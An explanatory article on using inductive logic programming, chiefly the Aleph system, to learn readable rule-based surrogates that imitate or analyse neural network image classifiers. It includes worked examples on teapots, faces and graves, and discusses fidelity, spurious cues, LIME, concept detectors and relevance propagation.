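# Inductive logic programming as a surrogate for neural networks: imitating behaviour and analysing concepts and relations

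## What inductive logic programming is and how it serves as a surrogate

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that finds if-then rules from examples. An ILP system receives facts about a set of objects, a list of objects that belong to a class, and a list of objects that do not. It then searches for rules that tell the two lists apart. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. ILP did well early on in chemistry, where a molecule's activity depends on how its atoms connect and chemists want to read what the machine has learned.

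Researchers have since also used ILP to learn rules that describe the behaviour of a trained neural network, without changing the network itself. Much of this work comes from the University of Bamberg and concerns image classifiers, many of them small and old by current standards. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that learn preferences.

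### Opaque networks and readable stand-ins

A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic, using numbers (parameters) set during training. Anyone who has the model can look at every parameter, but there are so many, and few mean anything on their own. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion. Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, notes that inspecting the weight matrices reveals little about what a model is doing. This is what people mean when they call networks opaque, or black boxes.

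Rabold describes a 2016 case in which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose training photographs in which every wolf appeared with snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label a picture "wolf" whenever it contained snow or a light surface, and it would have been highly accurate on test photographs chosen the same way.

Replacing the network with ILP tends to reduce accuracy on real problems. ILP works on facts, so somebody must first turn each picture into facts, and Rabold points out that important aspects of the picture can get lost in the conversion. Another option is to keep the network, called the *base model*, for the decisions and add a second, readable model, called its *surrogate*, to explain them. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) explains that the surrogate is trained on inputs labelled by the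 base model, and that its users assume it therefore approximates the base model's logic. This assumption may be wrong, since two models can agree on every answer but reach those answers differently.

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* defines surrogates formally. Let *f* be the function that the network computes, *A* a region of its input space and *T* a candidate surrogate. L(*T*, *f*, *A*) measures how badly *T* matches *f* on *A*, and Ω(*T*) measures the complexity of *T*, for example by counting its rules. *T* approximates the network on *A* if it nearly minimises L, and it also explains the network there if Ω(*T*) is low. The surrogate is global if *A* covers all inputs and local if *A* is the neighbourhood of a single input, in which case it holds only for that decision. In *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks*, Finzel (2025) distinguishes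 two ways that rules learned by ILP can serve as surrogates: they can imitate the base model's outputs, or analyse them in terms of concepts and relations.

### The learning problem and how to read a rule

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce the learning problem with four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, while Claire and Dave are estate agents. Alice and Claire enjoy lego. Only Alice is happy. An ILP system stores each of these observations as a fact, such as `enjoys_lego(alice)`, in which `enjoys_lego` is a *predicate* (a named property or relation) and `alice` a constant. A rule that fits the four people is:

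```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The notation is that of the programming language Prolog. The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". To the left of the sign stands the head of the rule, to the right its body. Names with a capital letter are variables, which can stand for any object, so the rule reads: anyone who is a lego builder and enjoys lego is happy. A variable that occurs only in the body means "there is some". Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, give the example

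```
face(Example) :- contains(Example, Part), isa(Part, nose).
```

Under this rule, an image is a face if it contains a part that is a nose. When several rules share a head, the head holds if any one of them applies.

The general problem has three ingredients: background knowledge B (the facts, plus any general rules the user wants to supply), positive examples E+ and negative examples E−. The system has to find a set of rules H, the *theory*, that meets two conditions:

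- for every e in E+, B and H together entail e (the theory is *complete*);
- for every e in E−, B and H together do not entail e (the theory is *consistent*).

B and H entail e if e must be true whenever B and H are. A rule with only `lego_builder(A)` in its body would entail that Bob is happy, and one with only `enjoys_lego(A)` would entail that Claire is, so both fail on consistency. A rule about estate agents fails on completeness because it doesn't entail that Alice is happy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, list two further conditions, which concern the task more than the theory: B must not contradict the negative examples, and B alone must not entail the positive ones, since there would then be nothing to learn.

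Two conventions are important when the objects are images. First, ILP usually treats whatever it cannot prove as false (the *closed world assumption*). If nobody recorded that Bob enjoys lego, the system assumes he does not, and it likewise assumes that an unrecorded handle is absent. Second, most systems look for a theory that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible, because real examples contain errors and a theory that is both complete and consistent may be hard to find. A rule *covers* an example if the rule holds for that example.

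### Aleph's covering loop on five images

Finzel's and Rabold's groups both mainly use Aleph, an ILP system by Ashwin Srinivasan of the University of Oxford. Its manual, reprinted on SWI-Prolog's *aleph* page, describes a four-step loop: select an example, build the most specific rule for it, search for a better and more general rule, and remove the examples the new rule covers. Five invented images are enough to illustrate this loop.

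| Image | True class | Recorded facts |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | teapot | handle, spout, lid; spout right of handle |
| t2 | teapot | handle, spout; spout right of handle |
| t3 | teapot | handle, painted flowers (the spout points away from the camera) |
| v1 | vase | handle, painted flowers |
| v2 | vase | handle, spout (really a pouring lip); spout above handle |

In Prolog the entries become facts such as `has(t1, lid)` and `right_of(t1, spout, handle)`. The three teapots form E+ and the two vases E−.

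Aleph begins with t1. It collects everything the background knowledge contains about this image and writes it into one long rule, the *bottom clause*, with the image's name replaced by a variable:

```
teapot(A) :- has(A, handle), has(A, spout), has(A, lid),
             right_of(A, spout, handle).
```

In this set, the rule is true only of t1. Aleph then searches subsets of the rule's conditions for a more general rule, trying short rules before long ones. By default, it scores each candidate by the number of positive examples the candidate covers minus the number of negative ones.

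| Body of the rule | Teapots covered | Vases covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty (everything is a teapot) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `has(A, handle)` | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| `has(A, spout)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `has(A, lid)` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `right_of(A, spout, handle)` | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The default settings don't allow a rule to cover any negative examples, which rules out the first three rows. The best remaining rule is `teapot(A) :- right_of(A, spout, handle)`, and no rule with more conditions scores higher. Aleph adds this rule to the theory, removes t1 and t2 from the list of examples still to cover, and starts again with t3.

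The search fails here because every rule general enough to include t3 also includes v1. The bottom clause for t3 contains a handle and painted flowers, and v1 has both features. Aleph then stores the example itself as a fact, `teapot(t3).`, and stops because no positive examples remain. The finished theory consists of one rule and one fact.

This theory is complete and consistent, but the bare fact is memorised and applies to no other image. A theory made up mostly of such facts would score perfectly on the examples it came from and be nearly useless on new ones, so a reader should always check how much of a theory consists of rules. According to the manual, Aleph leaves out bare facts if the user sets the minimum number of positive examples per rule to 2. In this example, that leaves t3 uncovered.

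Aleph also limits each rule to four literals (single conditions, counting the head) unless the user raises the limit. It constructs no rules unless the user declares which predicates may appear in them. By default, Aleph works through the examples in file order, and according to the manual, the theory can depend on that order. The order makes no difference in the teapot case, because the rule and the bare fact do not overlap. A slower command removes the dependence by generalising every example, but the resulting rules usually overlap heavily.

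### Replacing the true class with the model label

So far the teapot theory describes teapots. To make it describe a neural network, the user changes how the examples are sorted. An image goes into E+ if the network labels it a teapot and into E− if it does not, whatever the image shows. The facts and the learning algorithm can stay the same.

The step is also used outside ILP. *ReasonX* (2026), which works with decision trees, does this in a few lines of code. The network predicts a label for every input, and the tree trains on these predictions instead of the original classes. For a local surrogate, the user first generates a neighbourhood around the chosen input, which the network then labels. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) sorts the images for Aleph by "model truth", the network's classification of each image. Rabold and colleagues drew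 their examples from images that the network had classified as positive or negative, and looked for cases close to its decision boundary.

Suppose that a network gets four of the five images right but labels v2, the vase with the pouring lip, a teapot. E+ now contains t1, t2, t3 and v2, which leaves only v1 in E−. Aleph starts from t1 with the same bottom clause as before, but the scores have moved. The condition `has(A, spout)` covers three positive examples and no negative one, for a score of 3, while the spout to the right of the handle still covers only two. The condition `has(A, handle)` covers all four positive examples but also v1, so Aleph rejects it. The new theory is

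```
teapot(A) :- has(A, spout).
teapot(t3).
```

The new theory gets v2 wrong, as the network does, so it describes the network better than the old theory did, though it describes teapots worse. A surrogate has to reproduce the base model's mistakes as well as its successes. The usual measure of this is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the base model give the same label.

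The example also shows how a known weakness of ILP, its sensitivity to wrong labels, can be useful. This sensitivity comes from requiring strict completeness and consistency, and it is a drawback for learning about teapots themselves. Finzel and colleagues argue that it helps when the goal is to explain a flawed model, because the model's errors show up in the rules. A learner that tolerated exceptions, as the newer ILP system Popper can, might have treated v2 as noise and kept the simpler rule about the handle. But the argument holds only as far as the facts are right. The theory includes a bare fact about t3 because the spout pointed away from the camera and nobody recorded it. A reader cannot tell from the theory alone whether such a fact reflects a gap in the recorded facts or a quirk of the network.

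### What rules can express and heatmaps cannot

The usual way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a copy of the image in which colour marks the pixels that counted towards the decision. Rabold and colleagues object that a heatmap can show only which pieces of an image mattered together. Their plainest case is a classifier that separates towers from bungalows. In a tower the windows sit above each other, in a bungalow beside each other. A heatmap lights up the windows in both pictures, and a list of the features present contains "window" in both. The difference lies in a relation between the windows, and a rule can name it:

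```
stacked(A) :- window(A, B), window(A, C), top_of(B, C).
side_by_side(A) :- window(A, B), window(A, C), right_of(B, C).
tower(A) :- stacked(A), not side_by_side(A).
```

The last line also contains a negation. In Prolog, `not` succeeds when the system fails to prove what follows it, so an ordinary house with two rows of windows is stacked but does not count as a tower. Absence is hard to show in a heatmap. If a classifier judges a person harmless because they are holding a flower and no weapon, the heatmap can highlight the flower, but it has no pixels to highlight for the missing weapon. Quantities are also hard to show. Rabold and colleagues describe a wheel rim that passes inspection because all the blowholes (small casting defects) in its supporting parts are smaller than half a millimetre. Highlighting the blowholes does not show that all of them are below that size.

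Recursion, a rule that refers to itself, goes further still. Schmid, in *Inductive Programming as Approach to Comprehensible Machine Learning*, illustrates it with a family tree in which Jake is the parent of Alice, Alice of Ted, and Ted of Bob. Two rules define ancestry over any number of generations:

```
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), ancestor(Z, Y).
```

The visual counterpart is a row of stones in which each is larger than the one before, however many there are.

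An ordinary table with a column for "spout right of handle" would have been enough for the five images. Schmid concedes that relations can become columns but considers the conversion tedious and lossy, and the window example supports this. A facade with *k* windows has *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs, each of which needs its own column for every relation, and the columns are meaningful only if the windows are numbered consistently from one building to the next. According to Cropper and Dumančić, representing addition over *n* numbers takes *n*³ features in a table but one line in a logic program. A logic program needs neither the extra columns nor the fixed numbering, because its variables can range over whatever windows the image contains.

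A particular system still won't find everything the language can express. Aleph's default proof method, for instance, suits rules without recursion. Schmid also calls symbolic learners brittle and poor at handling noise, and finds complex non-linear boundaries hard to express in logic. She suggests combining verbal and visual explanations, and the wolves and huskies example shows why that is sensible. A heatmap could have marked the snow even if nobody had thought of it beforehand, whereas an ILP theory could include snow only if somebody had supplied a predicate for it.

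## Choosing between imitation and analysis

Before learning any rules, a user has to decide whether they are for imitating the network or analysing it, the two uses Finzel distinguishes. Aleph may do exactly the same work in both cases, but the user will make different claims about the network, and those claims need different evidence.

### The works behind the distinction

For imitation, Finzel cites one paper, *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* by Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018). Its images show invented ancient graves from either the iron age or the viking age. No neural network took part. A program drew the graves at random and sorted them by fixed rules, and this sorting stood in for the classifier. A grave counted as iron age if it had at least two of three properties: a narrow outline, thick corner stones and an orientation to the north. Aleph received one iron age grave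 to explain, nine other iron age graves and ten viking ones. For a grave with all three properties it returned

```
iron(X) :- north(X).
```

Rabold notes in his dissertation that this rule is close to the program's rules but is not one of them. The three properties allow eight combinations, and the learned rule gets two of them wrong: a grave that faces north and has neither of the other properties, and a narrow grave with thick corner stones that faces elsewhere. If all eight combinations are equally common, the rule agrees with the program in 75% of cases. For another grave with the same three properties, Aleph added a second rule, `iron(X) :- narrow(X), thick(X)`, which raises the agreement to 87.5%. Both surrogates were local and only had to be right about graves similar to the chosen one, so scoring them on all eight combinations is a stricter test than they were built for. The experimenters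 had written the sorting rules themselves, so they could confirm that orientation played a part, an advantage that work on real networks lacks.

For analysis, Finzel cites five works that have little in common. *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* (Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid, 2020) describes a hypothetical system for colon tumours. Microscope scans of the tumour class pT3 are the positive examples, and scans of other classes are the negative ones. The rules describe where tissues lie relative to each other, because a tumour that has grown past the muscle into fat is more serious than one still inside the mucosa, the lining of the gut. The labels may come from a black-box classifier or from human experts. If they come from experts, the rules describe the experts' decisions and do not explain a network.

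*Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) extends Aleph so that doctors can ask for an explanation in words and correct either the decision or the explanation. A third work presents CoReX, a method by Finzel and colleagues that takes its concepts from features inside the network. The other two are a broad survey of explainable AI and DeepProbLog, a system that joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic program. Rabold distinguishes DeepProbLog from a surrogate learned after training because its rules are fixed in advance and it trains their probabilities together with the networks. The case for using ILP surrogates for analysis therefore rests mainly on the three works from Bamberg.

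Under Finzel's general definition, a surrogate takes its inputs from the base model's internals or from the output of another explanation method. The grave experiment doesn't fit this definition because the drawing program supplied the facts. Her distinction between imitation and analysis is easier to apply if one bases it on purpose and ignores where the facts come from.

Her article is less consistent about what analysis can establish. The table of terms describes rule-based explanations as a way to uncover patterns in the data that influenced the model's output. In the later, more cautious discussion, a surrogate used to explain data shows which characteristics were "prevalent in the data" and could therefore have led to a decision. A characteristic can be prevalent without having influenced anything, so the two claims need different evidence.

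### Prediction, use and description

Suppose Aleph has learned `teapot(A) :- right_of(A, spout, handle)` from a network's labels. Someone who presents this rule as an explanation could mean any of three things.

One claim is that the rule predicts the output, meaning that the network will label an image a teapot if the spout is to the right of the handle, and otherwise it won't. High fidelity on images that Aleph did not learn from is evidence for this. A single disagreement is enough to refute the claim that the rule always works, but refuting the claim that it usually works requires a low rate of agreement. Learning from model labels instead of true classes can raise fidelity substantially, according to *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020).

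Overall fidelity can overstate how well the rules describe the network. Suppose a network sorts 100 images into two classes and gets 95 right. A theory that captures the true classes perfectly, but nothing specific to this network, agrees with it on those 95 images and on none of its five errors. *NN2Rules* (2022) therefore reports fidelity on the errors separately, because people often want explanations in order to understand errors. High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the rules do well on the original task. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a neural network that estimated medical insurance costs, but underperformed at predicting the actual costs.

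Someone could also mean that the network *uses* what the rule describes, so that the position of the spout affects the network's computation. Matching labels cannot establish this. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity (agreement between predictions) from internal fidelity (agreement between decision processes). One way to estimate internal fidelity is to rank the input features by importance in both models and compare the rankings. But this is indirect, and two models could rank the features alike but combine them differently.

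A more direct test is to change only what the rule mentions, either by editing the image so that the spout moves or by masking the matching features inside the network. A change in the label supports the claim, while an unchanged label across many images is strong evidence against it. However, a network could also keep the same label by falling back on a second cue.

A test of what the network depends on has to change the network or its input. *From MLPs to Logic*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, approximated a breast cancer classifier with 14 rules and then deleted rules one at a time. Deleting one of the rules lowered the set's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.36. This shows how much the rule set depends on that rule, but it is not evidence about the original network, which was unchanged. The paper warns against reading the rules as an exact representation of the network.

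The third possible meaning is that the rule *describes* the inputs that the network groups together. For example, most images with the label "teapot" show a spout to the right of a handle, and most other images do not. To support this claim, the user needs correct facts and a count of how often the property occurs in both groups, since a property found in 96% of the "teapots" means little if 96% of the other images have it too. Errors in the facts or different counts in a larger sample would undermine the claim. It could still be true if an experiment showed that the spout has no effect on the network.

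Descriptions of this kind often hold for only part of a class. Finzel and colleagues point out that their rule about the spout applies only to teapots that face right. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, account for this by scoring each rule only on the inputs it covers. A description can be valuable even if it makes no claim about what the network uses. Finzel reports that groups of similar ILP rules exposed an uneven distribution of features in pictures of faces, with smiles and long hair common among the women. This is useful to know before training on those pictures.

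Imitation needs only the claim about prediction. Analysis may involve use or description, and Finzel's distinction does not specify which. Her cautious reading is a description plus a guess about use. The guess is useful because it gives the user something specific to test.

### The older division by access to the network

Researchers have long classified rule-extraction methods by how much of the network they examine. Alsowail and colleagues give the current definitions. *Decompositional* methods examine the internal activations and weights. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and fit a readable model to its inputs and outputs. *Eclectic* methods combine the two. TREPAN trains a decision tree using only the labels that a network produces, and *NN2Rules* classifies it as pedagogical.

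Both pedagogical and decompositional methods can be used to imitate a network. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of the field, fitting a simpler model to a network's predictions is pedagogical, and fitting the same kind of model to its hidden and output units is decompositional. In both cases the simpler model stands in for the network. Rabold likewise presents some methods that need only inputs and outputs and another that reads internal features to find eyes, noses and mouths. He scores the rules from this last method by how well they reproduce the network's labels, which is a test of imitation.

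The same goes for analysis. The tumour rules of Bruckert and colleagues need no access to a classifier beyond its labels, while CoReX examines the network's internals and also reports fidelity.

Access to the internals helps because the facts can then refer to features that the network has computed, but some of those features may have little effect on the decision. A decompositional method could avoid this problem by translating the whole network into logic. However, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) argue in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* that an exact translation may be no easier to understand than the network, while an approximate one may fail to match the network's behaviour because the available predicates are inadequate.

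Deep relational machines are unusually well suited to explanation by logical rules because their inputs are already true-or-false logical features, such as whether a molecule contains a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. Rules about such a network can use the same vocabulary as its inputs. An image classifier receives pixels, so the rules may not have a predicate for what it has learned to detect.

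### A border artefact

A hypothetical example shows how much the three claims can differ. A network classifies 100 images, and a scanner has left a thin dark line along the border of 50 of them. The network labels an image a teapot exactly when this line is present, and nothing else in the image affects the label. By coincidence, most of the images from that scanner show teapots that face right. Aleph has predicates for spouts, handles and their positions, but none for the line.

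| | Line present (label: teapot) | Line absent (label: not teapot) |
|---|---|---|
| Spout right of handle | 48 | 1 |
| Spout not right of handle | 2 | 49 |

If the user allows a rule to cover one negative example, Aleph can return `teapot(A) :- right_of(A, spout, handle)`. The rule and the network agree on the 48 images in the top left cell and the 49 in the bottom right, so fidelity is (48 + 49)/100 = 0.97.

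Suppose someone removes the line from every image. The network no longer labels anything a teapot, but the rule still holds for 49 images because the spouts have not moved. The rule wrongly predicts the network's label for all 49, so agreement falls to 51 out of 100, or 0.51. Suppose instead that the line stays and someone turns the pot round in those 49 images. The rule then holds for no images, but the network still labels the same 50 images teapots, so agreement is 0.50.

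The rule predicts well as long as new images come from the same source, but not once the scanner is repaired. It accurately describes the images, since the spout is to the right of the handle in 96% of those labelled "teapot" and in 2% of the rest, but it is wrong about what the network uses. It still passes Finzel's cautious test, because the position of the spout was prevalent in the data and, as far as anyone could tell from the labels, could have led to the decisions.

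Researchers have found real cases of this, which they call Clever Hans effects, where the output is right for the wrong reason. Finzel and colleagues mention a classifier that recognised images as horses because of a copyright text or the background.

Aleph cannot find the true rule without a predicate for the line, as with the snow in the wolf photographs. Low fidelity would have been a sign to the user that something was missing, but the spout is such a good substitute for the line that there is hardly any sign.

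### Several theories, one fidelity score

Even with the predicate supplied, the scores may not favour the rule that uses it. Suppose that a program now records border lines as facts, but overlooks 3 of the 50. The rule `teapot(A) :- border_line(A)` holds for 47 of the images that the network labels teapots and for none of the others. It agrees with the network on 47 + 50 = 97 images, so its fidelity is 0.97, the same as that of the rule about the spout. Both rules also get 47 on Aleph's default score (47 − 0 for the line and 48 − 1 for the spout). Aleph would pick the line by default, because it doesn't allow a rule to cover any negatives. But if the user had permitted one exception, these numbers would give no reason to prefer either rule.

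This is an example of the *Rashomon effect*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Finzel uses the term when several explanations of one model differ and it is hard to decide which is faithful. She suggests suppressing the concepts that each explanation mentions and comparing how far the model's performance drops. The border case shows why that works better than more counting. With the lines removed, the rule about the line agrees with the network on all 100 images and the rule about the spout agrees on 51.

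Srinivasan and colleagues choose between equally accurate explanations differently, by asking experts which predicates are relevant to the domain and favouring theories that use them. As intended, this tends to produce explanations that experts find meaningful. But expert preference is a poor guide to whether the network has learned something no expert would. It would probably lead to the wrong choice here, because anyone who knows about teapots would call the spout relevant and a line on the border irrelevant.

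When a doctor corrects a rule in Schmid and Finzel's system, the correction becomes a constraint on learning. This is an improvement if the rules make the decisions, but if they are a surrogate for a separate network, the correction may bring them closer to medical knowledge and further from the network, whose behaviour stays the same until someone retrains it. A user who wants to check a network against medical knowledge should therefore keep the uncorrected rules, and test whether the network uses the properties in them before asking a doctor whether those properties are the right ones.

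| Purpose | Job | What the rules must do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network's outputs | Imitation | Predict the label | Fidelity on new inputs of the kind the rules will meet, with the network's errors counted separately |
| Finding a spurious cue | Analysis | Name what the network uses | A predicate for the suspected cue, and a change in the output when someone removes or adds the cue alone |
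| Checking the network against expert knowledge | Analysis | Name what the network uses | The same kind of test for each property in the rules, then an expert's judgement of those properties |
| Describing a dataset as the network sorts it | Analysis | Describe the groups | Correct facts, and counts of each property inside and outside the group |

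## Turning images and network features into logical facts

The step from a picture to facts such as `contains(f1, n1)` and `isa(n1, nose)` is called *symbolisation*. Imitation and analysis both depend on it.

The Bamberg researchers have taken their facts from four sources. Some datasets already include symbols. For others, LIME can rank regions of the image, a trained detector can find parts in the network's internal features, or concept relevance propagation (CRP) can trace an output back through individual filters. Only detectors and CRP use information from inside the network.

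### Symbols that come with the data

The program that drew the ancient graves also generated the facts about them. According to Rabold, it records a grave as narrow if its axis ratio is below 0.5, and as facing north if it lies within 45 degrees of the vertical. One grave has the facts `narrow(x1)`, `thick(x1)`, `north(x1)` and `few(x1)`, where `few` means at most ten stones. A second version of the drawings adds a row of five inner stones, with facts about which stones are neighbours and which are larger.

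These facts contain no detection errors, but few photographs come with such facts. They also depend on cut-offs that the network may not use. Two graves with axis ratios of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost identical, and a network might well treat them alike, but only one counts as narrow in the facts. The facts don't depend on the network, so networks with different internal features would all get the same description of the same grave.

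### Image regions ranked by LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) comes from the same 2016 paper as the wolf and husky classifier. It needs only a network's inputs and outputs. Rabold (2023), in *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming*, a master's thesis from 2018, explains how it works on images. An algorithm first divides the image into *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then makes many copies of the image, hides a random selection of patches in each copy by painting them in their mean colour, and runs the network on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model to the network's scores:

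```
score ≈ w0 + w1·z1 + w2·z2 + ... + wK·zK
```

Here `z1` is 1 if the first patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and so on for the others. Copies that resemble the original count more in the fit. Showing a patch with a large positive weight tends to raise the score, and showing one with a large negative weight tends to lower it.

Rabold's program turns the patches into facts automatically. It records each patch's size and nearest named colour, such as olive or saddlebrown. It then keeps a percentage of the patches, set by the user, that have the largest weights, positive or negative, and records which of these lie to the left of or above which others.

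The quality of the facts depends on the patches. Patch borders follow edges in the image, so a patch may contain half an eye, or an eye plus some of the cheek. Some properties also don't belong to any particular patch. Rabold mentions a photograph that a classifier labelled "retro" because of its sepia tone. Every patch contributes to that label, so ranking the patches is useless.

A linear model can also miss patches that matter. Suppose a network gives the label "unicycle" a score of 1 if exactly one of two wheels is visible, and 0 otherwise. If the four possible copies of the image, with each wheel shown or hidden, count equally, both wheels get a weight of 0, because showing one wheel raises the score when the other is hidden and lowers it by the same amount when the other is visible. A user who keeps only the highest-ranked patches would then discard both wheels, even though they decide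 the label.

### Concept detectors

The image classifiers studied in Bamberg are mostly convolutional networks. Each layer passes a set of *filters*, small arrays of weights, across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers (activations) showing how strongly it responds at each position. The activations of all filters in the layer at a given position form a vector *v*.

A concept detector is a simple classifier on these vectors. It has a concept vector *c* and a threshold *t*, and it reports the concept at a position if

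⟨*c*, *v*⟩ > *t*,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Take a layer with three filters, a nose detector with *c* = (2, −1, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. At a position where *v* = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8), the inner product is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, so the detector reports a nose. Where *v* = (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), it is 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.1, and the detector reports none.

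Training *c* and *t* requires images in which the concept is already marked pixel by pixel. For their face networks, Rabold and colleagues used 452 such images per concept for training and validation, and 48 for testing. Public collections of marked images exist, but Rabold warns that they may lack the concepts a specialist needs.

Training on the same concept several times gives different concept vectors, so Rabold and colleagues trained 15 detectors for each concept and layer and averaged them. They measured success by overlap, which is the area marked as the concept by both the detector and the correct marking, divided by the area marked by at least one of them. In the best layers the overlap was above 0.22 for every concept. This is low, partly because the grids of activations are much coarser than the image, but it can be enough to locate a nose. The method needs concepts that vary little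 in size, and it assumes a fixed number of each (one nose, one mouth, two eyes).

A working detector shows that the layer contains information about noses, though the later layers may ignore it.

### Relevance traced back to single filters

CRP starts from the output and asks which filters contributed to it. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a share of the output score backwards from each layer to the one before. Finzel and colleagues give the basic rule. If neuron *i* has activation `a_i` and feeds neuron *j* in the next layer with weight `w_ij`, its relevance is

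```
R_i = sum over j of  [ a_i·w_ij / (sum over k of a_k·w_kj) ] · R_j
```

Each neuron *j* thus divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose that a neuron with relevance 4 receives input from three filters:

| Filter | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handle | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6/8 × 4 = 3 |
| spout | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4/8 × 4 = 2 |
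| painted flowers | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2/8 × 4 = −1 |

The contributions add up to 8 and the relevances to 4, so no relevance is lost. If the spout filter also supplies half the input of another neuron with relevance 2, it receives 1 more unit of relevance, for a total of 3. The flowers have negative relevance because they count against the label.

CRP finds where in the image a single filter's relevance comes from by setting the other filters in the layer to zero and continuing backwards to the pixels. CoReX draws a polygon around the resulting region and records the filter as a concept at that place, with a plus or minus sign for its relevance.

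This requires no marked images, and it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But CRP assumes that each filter stands for one concept in every image. Rabold reports that earlier work on concept detectors (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) found concepts spread over several filters. A detector can represent such a concept because its concept vector combines filters, while CRP would treat each filter's part as a separate concept.

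### From positions to relations

A program can compute how the parts lie relative to each other once each part has a position. Rabold and colleagues take the largest connected area that a detector marks (the two largest for eyes) and use the center of its bounding box as the part's position. For example, a nose area that runs from 100 to 124 horizontally and from 110 to 140 vertically gets the position (112, 125).

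Part A is `top_of` part B if A is higher and the horizontal offset between them is at most twice the vertical one. For `left_of`, the roles of the two directions are swapped. Consider a face with these invented positions, in pixels from the left and top edges of the image:

| Part | Concept | From left | From top |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | eye | 80 | 90 |
| e2 | eye | 144 | 90 |
| n1 | nose | 112 | 125 |
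| m1 | mouth | 112 | 165 |

The eye e1 is 32 pixels to the left of the nose and 35 pixels above it. Since 32 is less than 2 × 35, e1 is on top of the nose, and since 35 is less than 2 × 32, it is also to the left of it. The mouth is 75 pixels below e1, which is more than 2 × 32, so e1 is on top of the mouth but not to the left of it. The complete facts for the face are:

```
contains(f1, e1).   isa(e1, eye).
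contains(f1, e2).   isa(e2, eye).
contains(f1, n1).   isa(n1, nose).
contains(f1, m1).   isa(m1, mouth).

left_of(e1, e2).    left_of(e1, n1).    left_of(n1, e2).

top_of(e1, n1).     top_of(e2, n1).     top_of(n1, m1).
top_of(e1, m1).     top_of(e2, m1).
```

Rabold and colleagues leave out `right_of` and `bottom_of`, since a rule can express them by swapping the arguments.

Small errors in position can change which facts hold. If the detector placed the mouth 12 pixels higher, its vertical offset from each eye would shrink to 63 pixels, and `left_of(e1, m1)` and `left_of(m1, e2)` would also hold.

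The predicate definitions matter just as much. In CoReX, `above_of` compares only the heights of the two centres. An eye at (80, 90) is therefore above an ear at (190, 95), although the rule for `top_of` would reject the pair. CoReX also has predicates for eight compass directions, for touching, overlapping and containing, for closeness, and for lying between two other parts. Readers need the definitions because `right_of(A, B)` means A is to the right of B, while `middle_right(A, B)` means B is to the right of A.

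The analyst's program supplies all these relations, which is the main limit of the method. The network may have computed the features behind `isa(n1, nose)`, but the program derives `top_of(n1, m1)` from two positions and a definition, and would do so even if the network never compared the nose with the mouth. Two networks whose detectors find the same parts in the same places therefore get identical facts, even if only one of them depends on the arrangement. Rabold and colleagues justify their spatial predicates by noting that a network's later layers can encode such relations. This makes the relations worth considering, but it does not show that a particular network uses them.

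### The concept list, the layer and the cut-off

With detectors, the analyst chooses the concepts in advance. Rabold and colleagues chose eyes, nose and mouth for their faces and did not test whether these covered the information behind the network's decisions. They suggest starting from a much longer list, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant facts, or letting an algorithm find the concepts, though these may be harder to interpret. Even a long list of teapot parts would omit a dark line left by a scanner. CRP is better suited to finding such artefacts, and in one set of face photographs it led CoReX to a border artefact.

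The choice of layer also changes the facts. Rabold and colleagues excluded the very early layers, whose filters cover too little of the image to recognise a part. Among the remaining layers, they found that earlier ones represented their concepts best, though the best layer could differ between concepts. Finzel and colleagues use only the last convolutional layer, although CRP can examine others, because no thoroughly tested method exists for following relevance between concepts in different layers. For most of their datasets, they also kept the convolutional filters learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and retrained only the layers after them. The teapot network's filters are therefore general-purpose, and the relevance scores show how the network uses them for teapots.

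CoReX records a concept only if its relevance exceeds a cut-off, which the user sets as a quantile of the relevance scores. The cut-off is meant to keep the computation manageable, since every pair of concepts may produce several relations. The share of concepts it removes depends on the data. In the experiment on teapots and vases, 498 of the 512 filters were included in the background knowledge, compared with 670 of 2,048 in an experiment on images of colon tissue. The teapot figure is probably high because a filter is counted if it passes the cut-off in just one image.

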